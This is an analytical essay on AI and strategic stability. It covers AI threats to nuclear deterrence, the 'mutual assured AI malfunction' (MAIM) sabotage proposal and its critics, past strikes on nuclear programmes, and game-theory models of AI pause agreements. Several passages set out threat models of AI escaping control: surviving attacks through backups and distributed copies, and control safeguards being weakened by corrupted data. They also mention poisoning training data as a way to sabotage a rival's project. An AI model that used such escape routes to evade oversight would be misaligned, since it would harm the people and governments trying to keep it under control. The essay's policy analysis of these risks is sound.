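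A rival can also build weapons that avoid missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could take roundabout routes to avoid radar. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) describes the missile as partly a hedge against future American defences, although experts do not think Russia is about to lose its ability to retaliate. Such weapons can preserve deterrence and still make a crisis worse. If Russia launched Burevestnik early to protect it, the United States might think an attack had begun.

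### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten a second strike, and the hardest to assess. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers, and some are certainly vulnerable.

An attacker would have to disable enough of these parts at once, without being noticed beforehand. The attacker could not rehearse on the real network, because a failed test might look like the start of a war. Governments can keep the most important systems off outside networks and maintain several independent ways of sending an order. Fearon also suggests printed tables of random codes, which would still help if AI broke the encryption.

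Even a successful attack might delay retaliation by only hours. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. An attacker would therefore still have to find the submarines and launchers during the delay.

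### Certainty for one side, fear for the other

According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the attacker's gain from success exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the attacker's loss from the strike itself. If *I* is small enough to ignore, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds a ninth of the damage from retaliation. Few gains are worth losing a ninth of a country's cities, so in practice a leader needs to be nearly certain of success.

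AI is unlikely to give a leader enough confidence that a disarming strike would work. Such a strike involves thousands of steps that nobody can test together, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds of success. Lalwani imagines a president who is told that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to trust the system enough to launch hundreds of warheads, with no second attempt if it was wrong. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when no other country had the bomb.

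Some strategists think a strike could be worthwhile even if it destroyed only 90 percent of an arsenal. American policy has long valued "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. AI could make such a strike more tempting by reducing *D*. Better sensors can't determine how much damage is acceptable, because that is a political judgement.

The formula also assumes that a state is safe if it waits. Suppose instead that a leader expects the rival to strike first with probability *q*, causing the same damage *D*. Even with nothing to gain from victory, striking first then looks better whenever 1 − π is smaller than *q*, so the leader no longer needs to be nearly certain of disarming the rival. With the same arsenals on both sides, a leader with a 70 percent chance of success would wait if they put the risk of being attacked at 10 percent, but strike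 if they put it at 40 percent.

A weaker state usually can't disarm the stronger one, so this calculation seldom favors a strike. But the weaker state could still act rashly by launching as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles, or by letting local commanders fire without orders. Goldstein and Salib expect some governments to consider automatic launch systems, or even a threat to detonate a hidden stockpile at home and risk a nuclear winter. Each step makes a disarming strike less likely to succeed and an accidental war more likely. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*.

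A state could wrongly believe that AI threatens its nuclear deterrent. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects military AI to be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it, but they may well do so. They might also miss a real threat. If a country used AI to get more out of the intelligence it already collects, a rival would see no new satellites or factories that might prompt it to improve its defences. The country could not easily use this ability for blackmail, since revealing it would prompt the rival to hide its weapons better. But a rival that knows such a breakthrough could be invisible may assume one has already happened.

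The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. Fearon thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely and worries more that, in a crisis, each side will fear being hit first. Winter-Levy expects efforts to protect arsenals to cause arms racing and accidents. Fearon's camp has the better argument about deliberate attack, but Goldstein and Salib are right that maintaining deterrence could be very dangerous.

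### Abilities nobody can foresee

A superintelligent system might find a way to undo deterrence that no strategist has imagined. Fearon compares arguing against this possibility to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If a government disconnects its command system from outside networks, someone can propose an AI that brainwashes the operators. Fearon admits to having no answer to that, but proposes some limits, such as that AI can't break the laws of physics or predict the result of a coin toss that a general makes in private.

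The record of AI in science is a reason not to dismiss the objection. By the measure Generous and colleagues use, progress in predicting protein structures was slow between 1994 and 2016. An analyst extrapolating from it in 2016 would have expected the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, only in the 2070s, about half a century too late.

Nobody can show that deterrence will survive every possible AI system, and no list of ways to defeat it can be complete. But this objection gives no reason to think that a particular method exists, that one country would get it well before the others, or that its leaders would risk their cities on an untested method. Unforeseen inventions could also help the side hiding its weapons. The objection is strongest in an intelligence explosion, when discoveries might come faster than a rival could respond. Lalwani accepts that this could change the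 assessment.

Some nuclear powers would be more exposed than others. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that an arsenal mainly gives a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to develop its own AI and better protection. China has fewer warheads than Russia but a strong AI industry, so it is probably the safer of the two in the long run. Small nuclear powers are the most vulnerable.

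### What nuclear deterrence still restrains

For now, nuclear deterrence limits what a country could do with a decisive lead in AI. The country could not safely invade another major nuclear power or threaten to destroy it. Fear of nuclear retaliation also restrains open preventive attacks on a nuclear-armed AI leader, especially large ones. Covert sabotage is harder to deter with nuclear threats, because a threat of nuclear war over a damaged data centre is difficult to believe.

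Deterrence also does little for countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A country that leads in AI might therefore win one regional conflict after another without giving a nuclear rival enough reason to retaliate. Threats of punishment, including nuclear ones, are also weak against terrorists.

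Nuclear weapons offer no protection against loss of control, because an escaped AI system might have no people or cities to lose. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that an AI system could restore destroyed copies from backups, so it might accept losses that no human government would. Bombing the country where it runs would mostly kill the people it had harmed first, and copies elsewhere might survive. Threatening leaders who plan to build such a system will not help if they believe they can control it, or if it escapes by accident.

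Efforts to protect the deterrent could make losing control of AI more likely. Governments that fear for their command systems may give AI a larger role in them, while their rivals try to deceive that AI with false data. The Modern War Institute article warns that continually feeding an advanced system corrupted data could weaken the safeguards that keep it under control.

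## Deterring superintelligence by threatening sabotage

Nuclear weapons make it dangerous to attack a rival's AI programme openly, but they do much less to prevent covert sabotage. The best-known plan for deterring a race to superintelligence relies on this difference. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* and named it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

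### How MAIM would work

Under MAIM, a state that makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Rivals have reason to act because a state that builds a superintelligence may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of it, and puts everyone in danger if it loses control. A government that expects sabotage should conclude that a dash for superintelligence would fail, and not attempt one.

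The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no people involved. Using AI to help human researchers, as laboratories do now, would not count.

The sabotage would start small. Spies would find out what the rival was doing, and then insiders or hackers would quietly spoil a training run, for instance by tampering with the data. If that failed, the attacker could move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and after that to missile strikes on the building. The last step would be to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat missile strikes as a last resort that states probably won't need.

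They also want governments to make these confrontations less dangerous. Rivals would discuss the steps of escalation in advance, so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a general war. Rivals would also improve their cyberweapons, to reduce the need for bombing, and build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections would help them tell dangerous projects from data centres that run consumer chatbots. States are also asked not to protect their AI projects too well, because deterrence depends on rivals being able to sabotage them.

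Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM both as a policy and as a description of how AI superpowers already relate to each other. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the MAIM paper blurs the two. The description is partly true, because large AI projects are vulnerable and states have reasons to spy on them and prepare attacks. But deterrence also requires the other side to expect an attack, and in April 2025 critics could point to export controls but not to any threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress.

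### Why the nuclear comparison is loose

The two kinds of deterrence differ on almost every point that matters in a crisis.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat is | Destroying the attacker's cities | Disabling the rival's AI project |
| What triggers it | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| When states carry it out | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
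| What evidence they need | Missiles that radar and satellites can detect | Intelligence about what a laboratory is doing and how far it has got |
| Whether the threat lasts | Submarines and mobile launchers survive a first strike | The rival can repair the security flaw, move the project, or finish it and block further attacks |

The last difference weakens the analogy most. A government that doubts a radar warning can wait, because its submarines will still be there in an hour, but it may lose its chance to act if it waits to confirm a report about a rival's AI. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM therefore reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on striking first being futile.

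Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that critics hold MAIM to the wrong standard. They argue that it doesn't depend on retaliation, since the sabotage itself stops the project. It also only has to last for some years, until states can move to something more stable. Rivals don't have to know who carried out an attack either, because a state that expects sabotage from somebody already has less reason to race.

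Keeping attacks anonymous conflicts with the rest of the plan, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far. A training run that fails for no known reason does not work as a warning, since the victim may blame a faulty chip or the wrong country.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

MAIM requires each state to notice a dangerous project in time and leave harmless ones alone. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) doubts that either the United States or China could do this reliably.

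Chips, data centres and total computing power are the easiest things to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than its leading American competitors. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and it takes place at a dozen or more American laboratories, some with several sites. Spying is also dangerous, because agents who can tell how close a rival is to superintelligence can often steal what they need to get there first.

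False alarms would be common even with good intelligence, because real bids for dominance would probably be rare. Suppose analysts review a rival's programme 100 times, and the rival is making a real bid in five of those cases. If the analysts catch 90 percent of the real bids and raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other reviews, they will raise about 14 alarms. Nine or ten of these will be false, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times out of three.

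Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race rather than MAIM. They argue that intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects whatever the official doctrine is, and that a frightened government without a plan might do something worse than sabotage. A state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

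That reply is half right, because the uncertainty would exist without MAIM, but under MAIM governments would have to stand ready to act on it. MAIM also gives the state under observation a new reason to hide its progress. Arnold points out that such a state could rationally use disinformation to make its programme look less advanced than it is and so avoid sabotage.

In autumn 2026, Google gave conflicting accounts of whether AI was speeding up its research, which suggests how hard the judgement would be. A Chinese analyst could have used either account to support a recommendation.

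### Where to draw the line

AI research becomes automated gradually, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" because a state can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. David Abecassis makes a similar argument in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of superintelligence. Abecassis adds that AI abilities tend to improve together. A company that trains a model to be better at programming will probably also make it better at AI research, whether or not it wants to start an intelligence explosion.

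Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does include a line, fully autonomous AI research by a huge fleet of AI systems, and that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has yet taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives another example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. No one has defined exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would not respond.

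A vague threat can deter, but the examples offered in support involve events that both sides would recognise. A blackout is obvious to everyone in it, and radar can follow a jet across a border. By contrast, whether people still direct a laboratory's research depends on its internal working practices, and may be unclear even to its staff. People were still involved in most of Google's code changes in October 2026. It is hard to say whether the alarm should go off when that share falls to 50 percent, 10 percent or zero.

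Full automation is also a late point to respond. Abecassis thinks superintelligence could follow too quickly for a rival to detect the change and react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the interval at months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier line if the interval turned out to be shorter. Months might be enough for a cyberattack prepared in advance, but would leave very little time for two governments to agree on what their intelligence means, warn each other and escalate gradually from small attacks.

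The suggestion about inspections is circular, as Abecassis had already pointed out. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI until its rival opened its laboratories, but most governments would regard that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect frightened states to prefer mutual inspections to an unrestrained race. That could happen, but states would then be relying mainly on a negotiated agreement, with sabotage as the means of enforcing it.

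### Delay and escalation

Even a well-timed attack might not stop a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can usually go back to one from before the sabotage. They can also replace chips and move the work to other data centres. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), criticised MAIM within days of MAIM's publication. According to Mazarr's later account, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

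Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are easier to disrupt than this suggests. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. They add that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because the rival would have to divert money from research to protection.

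This is one of their better replies, because time is valuable in a fast race. At METR's doubling rate, a year's delay would leave a country's AI able to complete tasks only about a tenth as long as it otherwise could. But if the United States leads by seven months and China delays it by a year, China takes the lead, and the United States then has a strong reason to sabotage China. A delay helps to keep the peace only if the attacker slows down too, or if the two sides use the time to negotiate.

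An attack could also start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might decide that sabotage is riskier than living with an American lead. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoia.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that escalation will happen anyway if rational states race without cooperating, and that agreed steps would at least give leaders points at which to stop. Agreed steps would help, but the less violent ones may not remain available. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, warns that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks increasingly infeasible. States would then have only missiles to threaten each other with, a situation it describes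 as dangerously unstable.

MAIM therefore requires laboratories to stay vulnerable to foreign governments. If MAIM is to succeed, Delaney writes, the United States should not give its laboratories the highest level of cybersecurity. But a security hole that lets a foreign agency disable a model may also let it steal the model. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, counts theft as a form of maiming because it narrows the gap between states. Theft also spreads dangerous abilities to more states, and perhaps from them to groups that nobody can deter.

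### Whether the threat would change a rival's mind

Abecassis applies seven conditions from general deterrence theory to MAIM and thinks that it falls well short in its current form. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing a red line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The deterring state must also have a believable ability to act and the will to do so. The threatened cost must outweigh the gain, and the rival's leaders must care about costs and benefits.

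Hendrycks and Khoja call it "unhelpful" to compare MAIM with the assumptions behind mutual assured destruction, since nuclear deterrence has worked even when those assumptions didn't fully hold. This is a fair answer to Wildeford and Delaney, who check whether MAIM shares seven features of nuclear deterrence. It doesn't answer Abecassis, whose conditions apply just as well outside the nuclear case, for example to deterring an invasion of Taiwan.

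The condition about losses and gains is especially hard to meet. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr observed that a state that gives in loses its AI programme, which is about what it would lose in a successful attack. It might as well keep going and hope the attack fails.

Suppose a state's AI project costs 1 and would be worth 20 if it succeeded, and sabotage has a 90 percent chance of stopping it. The expected value of going ahead is 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1, so the state goes ahead. To deter it by sabotage alone, rivals would need a success rate above 95 percent. They could also threaten further punishment. If a stopped project brought additional losses of 2, the expected value would fall to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the state would give up. But the added punishment means attacking something other than the project, which is the part of MAIM most likely to lead to war. If success meant dominating the world,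 it could be worth far more than 20 times the project's cost, and the punishment would have to be correspondingly larger.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats can help even if the rival races anyway. The rival might choose a less risky method than full automation, and if it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable case for having some ability to disrupt a rival's project, but it is a much weaker claim than the one implied by the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that a bid for superintelligence is sure to fail.

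Assuming the United States leads in AI, Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that China will then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more.

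By Delaney's own definitions, however, the first two steps already produce that delay, so its probability is 42 percent. The 25 percent covers only the cases in which the United States also backs down. In the other 17 percent, China has seriously damaged the American programme and the United States refuses to back down. These figures are one researcher's guesses, but if they are right, MAIM leads to such a standoff in about two in five of the cases where the attacks work.

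It remains unclear whether governments would really attack. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney described missile strikes on a data centre as far outside accepted behaviour, while Hendrycks and Khoja predicted that norms would change as officials grasped the stakes. There are signs that this prediction was right. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official. The report recommends that the US government rehearse when and how it might step in to halt a Chinese AGI project.

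The options include bombing Chinese data centres before AGI exists, which drew press coverage such as Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, and also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, which weakens the case for taking such a risk. Still, a mainstream think tank is now asking officials to plan for something that seemed unacceptable a year earlier.

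### What past attacks achieved

States have attacked each other's nuclear programmes several times, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's.

In June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not strike back at the time. The raid closed off what might have been Iraq's easiest path to plutonium, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that it also led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. That programme had brought Iraq close to a nuclear weapon by the time the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991. It is therefore hard to say whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, or by how much.

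The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, was a more covert attack. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. According to the figure Abecassis uses, it probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and Iran soon replaced them. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear program range from a few months to two years. Iran did not respond with force, but American officials later blamed it for cyberattacks on US banks and on the Saudi oil company Aramco, where a virus wiped tens of thousands of computers.

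In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran responded by firing hundreds of missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, some at an American air base in Qatar. It then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for its highly enriched uranium. The attack may have slowed the programme, but it also made it harder to monitor, and MAIM requires states to be able to monitor their rivals' AI projects.

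The restraint ended on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran answered with drones and missiles against several Gulf states, as Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* recounts. The next day Iran hit data centres, a kind of attack that Hendrycks and colleagues had only written about. Amazon reported that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

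The strikes took two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati cloud region offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes outages in banking and payments. Services were still not back to normal on 11 March, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked the Bahrain site because of its work for the US military.

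These strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja's point that data centres are easy to damage. They are much weaker evidence about whether sabotage could stop a superintelligence project. The sites ran ordinary cloud services, and there is no sign that Iran's attack delayed the development of any advanced model. No one can identify a separate retaliation for the attack either, because the countries involved were already fighting.

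The nuclear cases support the critics' argument about delay. In each case, the programme survived the attack because the scientists still had their knowledge and the government still wanted the result. AI developers would have a further advantage because they could keep copies of a model and its code safely in another country while they repaired the data centre.

These cases don't establish how a great power would respond. The retaliation that followed Osirak and Stuxnet was mild, but Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither could do as much damage to the United States as China could. An American strike on a Chinese AGI project, or a Chinese strike on an American one, would be a direct attack on the homeland of a nuclear power.

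### Living with a rival's progress

The main alternatives to MAIM are meant to make a rival's AI less frightening rather than to stop it. In one version, which Mazarr calls "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also invest in intelligence on the other, keep up in AI and, above all, protect its infrastructure and society against AI-enabled attacks.

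Mazarr's argument depends on progress toward superintelligence being slower and less even than MAIM assumes. If progress comes in many small steps and reaches some fields years before others, there will be no single moment when one country gains control over all the others. Mazarr believes Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual and care as much about using AI as about having the best model.

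The proposals conflict over the protection of data centres. Mazarr wants to hide, disperse, defend and harden AI infrastructure so that nobody can disable it in a first strike. Under MAIM, these steps would alarm a rival because they could be preparations for an unstoppable bid for dominance. Mazarr's approach is better if neither side expects a sudden leap. If one side does, the commitment problem will undermine a promise not to attack, and the hardened data centres will make that promise look deceptive.

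Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy has a similar aim. It is meant to leave American leaders with choices whichever country reaches AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it down. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. The strategy draws on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

Rideout has a practical advantage over MAIM because a government can act on its own, without persuading its rival of anything or knowing how advanced that rival is. Much of the work would also be useful against criminals and terrorists. But some dangers may be too large to ride out. Better defences might limit the harm from an escaped superintelligence, but Frelinger and Mueller's strategy leaves states free to keep building superintelligence.

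MAIM is meant to address that danger by stopping a project before anyone loses control of it. Once a system has escaped, however, sabotaging the laboratory that built it may be pointless, because copies could be running elsewhere. Abecassis would therefore move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals can watch these far more easily than the habits of a research team, and they would have more time to respond. But the same chips also run the AI that hospitals, companies and armies want to use, so governments would have to give up some of those benefits long before they could be sure the danger was real.

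## When rivals would keep an agreement to pause AI

Two governments that fear each other's AI projects could agree to stop developing more capable systems instead of threatening sabotage. Both might prefer a pause to a race, but each might gain even more by secretly continuing while the other stopped. Game theory can show when that temptation would break a deal, and one recent model calculates how many months a deal could last.

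### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) describes two countries that each choose a cautious or an accelerated route to AGI. The first to reach it gets a bigger prize than the second. A country that accelerates while its rival stays cautious is more likely to be first. But if either accelerates, both suffer the same harm, for instance from AI that nobody controls.

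Abraham and colleagues use symbols, but numbers are easier to follow. Suppose the country that comes first gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of coming first. If only one is cautious, that country's chance is 30 percent. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two sizes of the shared harm.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if the shared harm is 10 | Payoff if the shared harm is 25 |
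|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Cautious | 66 | 51 |
| Cautious | Cautious | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 50 | 35 |
| Cautious | Accelerate | 34 | 19 |

When the harm is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 if they had shown restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of restraint alone would not stop either country from accelerating, because each gains by breaking it.

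When the harm is 25, a country that trusts its rival to be cautious prefers caution too, because caution gives it 60 and accelerating gives it 51. A country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating too. Both mutual restraint and a race are now stable, a situation game theorists call a coordination game.

In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, where A and B are the prizes for coming first and second, x is a cautious country's chance of beating an accelerating one, and c is the shared harm. In the example, the left side is 16, so restraint becomes possible once the harm exceeds 16.

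*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a harsher game, in which the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated but end up sabotaging each other. Root finds that "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike all make matters worse. Cooperation could become worthwhile once the model includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

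The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) calculates how likely a disaster must be for a mutual pause to be better for a country than building superintelligence alone. A country that builds it alone gains W if it keeps control, but everyone loses D if it doesn't. A mutual pause is better if the chance of losing control exceeds W/(W + D). If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 10 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more.

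The harm from losing the race affects how much a country risks by trusting its rival, but it does not affect this threshold, because nobody loses while both sides pause. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

Trust is not enough if the two governments disagree about the danger, because one sceptical government is enough to start the race. Suppose one government puts the shared harm at 25 and the other puts it at 10. The second accelerates whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, accelerates too. Abraham and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that both countries judge the risks the same way.

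A government may also race because it takes the danger seriously. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "saviour premium", the extra value of being first for a country that thinks its AI is safer than its rival's. If a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm and a country thinks its project is 5 percentage points more likely to avoid one, being first is worth an extra 50 units. The premium grows with the severity of the possible disaster.

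The same paper argues that a shared catastrophe, however large, cannot deter countries that are already racing. The table shows how this and Abraham and colleagues' claim can both be right, though they seem to conflict. When its rival accelerates, a country does better by 16 if it accelerates too, whether the harm is 10 or 25, because it suffers the harm either way. Fear of catastrophe can therefore help rivals stay out of a race together, but once they are racing, it gives neither a reason to stop alone.

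Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. Each country can then threaten to race permanently if the other cheats. This threat can sustain an agreement if AGI is probably many rounds away and, in the meantime, the countries do better when both are cautious than when both accelerate. The threat is weaker when AGI is likely to arrive soon, and it doesn't work unless each country can detect cheating in time.

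### How long a paused leader stays ahead

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates how much time that would be. The scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. If development continues at full speed, it ends 18 months later with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. One country leads the other by six months.

The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which is called diffusion. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) attributes much of China's progress to diffusion. Chinese companies use algorithms discovered in America and train their models on the output of American ones.

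In Gan's main example, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. Its contribution shrinks almost to nothing as the gap closes, so a follower slows down as it approaches a leader that has stopped, and needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, catching up would take ln(1 + u)/δ months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to progress from its own research when the leader stops.

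The 12 months is an assumption of the model, taken from the AI Futures Project, which judged that the United States leads by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Gan set the strength of diffusion to match, which implies that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, a share nobody has measured.

A leader could pause alone for up to 12 months without losing its lead. In Gan's simulation, spending a pause of that length on safety research lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent. A mutual pause of 12 months does little better, at 27 percent. The advantage of an agreement is that it allows a longer pause. The risk falls to 7 percent after a mutual pause of 24 months and to 2.3 percent after 36.

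These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If it does not, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

### Why the agreement runs out

During the pause, neither country makes its AI more capable, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that this doubles research capacity every year. A follower that breaks the deal later therefore starts with the same AI but more computing power. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

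The leader's response window is that time minus however long the leader needs to restart its own programme. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a breakout would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. The visible gap between the two countries stays the same, so a government that watched only the rival's AI models would not notice that the window had shrunk.

Gan then asks whether each country would rather comply. Each values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and the two share control equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

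Keeping the agreement is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. A successful breakout is worth 3.2, a race is worth 1.0, and waiting while the other side breaks out is worth only 0.6. Without inspections, this is another prisoner's dilemma.

If inspectors find a breakout within the response window, the other country restarts and the cheating country gets only 1.0, the same as in a race. Compared with complying, cheating gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. Cheating therefore has no expected benefit once the chance of discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

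The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32 percent. That much monitoring costs each country 0.86 at the start of the pause, 1.20 after a year and 1.80 after two years. The agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country would keep it at a cost of 1.80. The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. Gan's rule is that cooperation can last until deterring a breakout costs either country more than it gains from the deal.

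A 32 percent chance of discovery is a low standard, because a breakout would still succeed about two times in three. The deal holds only because attempting one is not worthwhile on average. A government that feared for its survival would probably want better odds of discovery, but in this example it could not get them at a price both sides would accept. Even at the start, the most either country would pay buys a 49 percent chance.

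The date moves a good deal when Gan changes the example.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the deal holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The deal never starts |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
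| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

The example applies only up to month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. If a follower began cheating after that, the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up.

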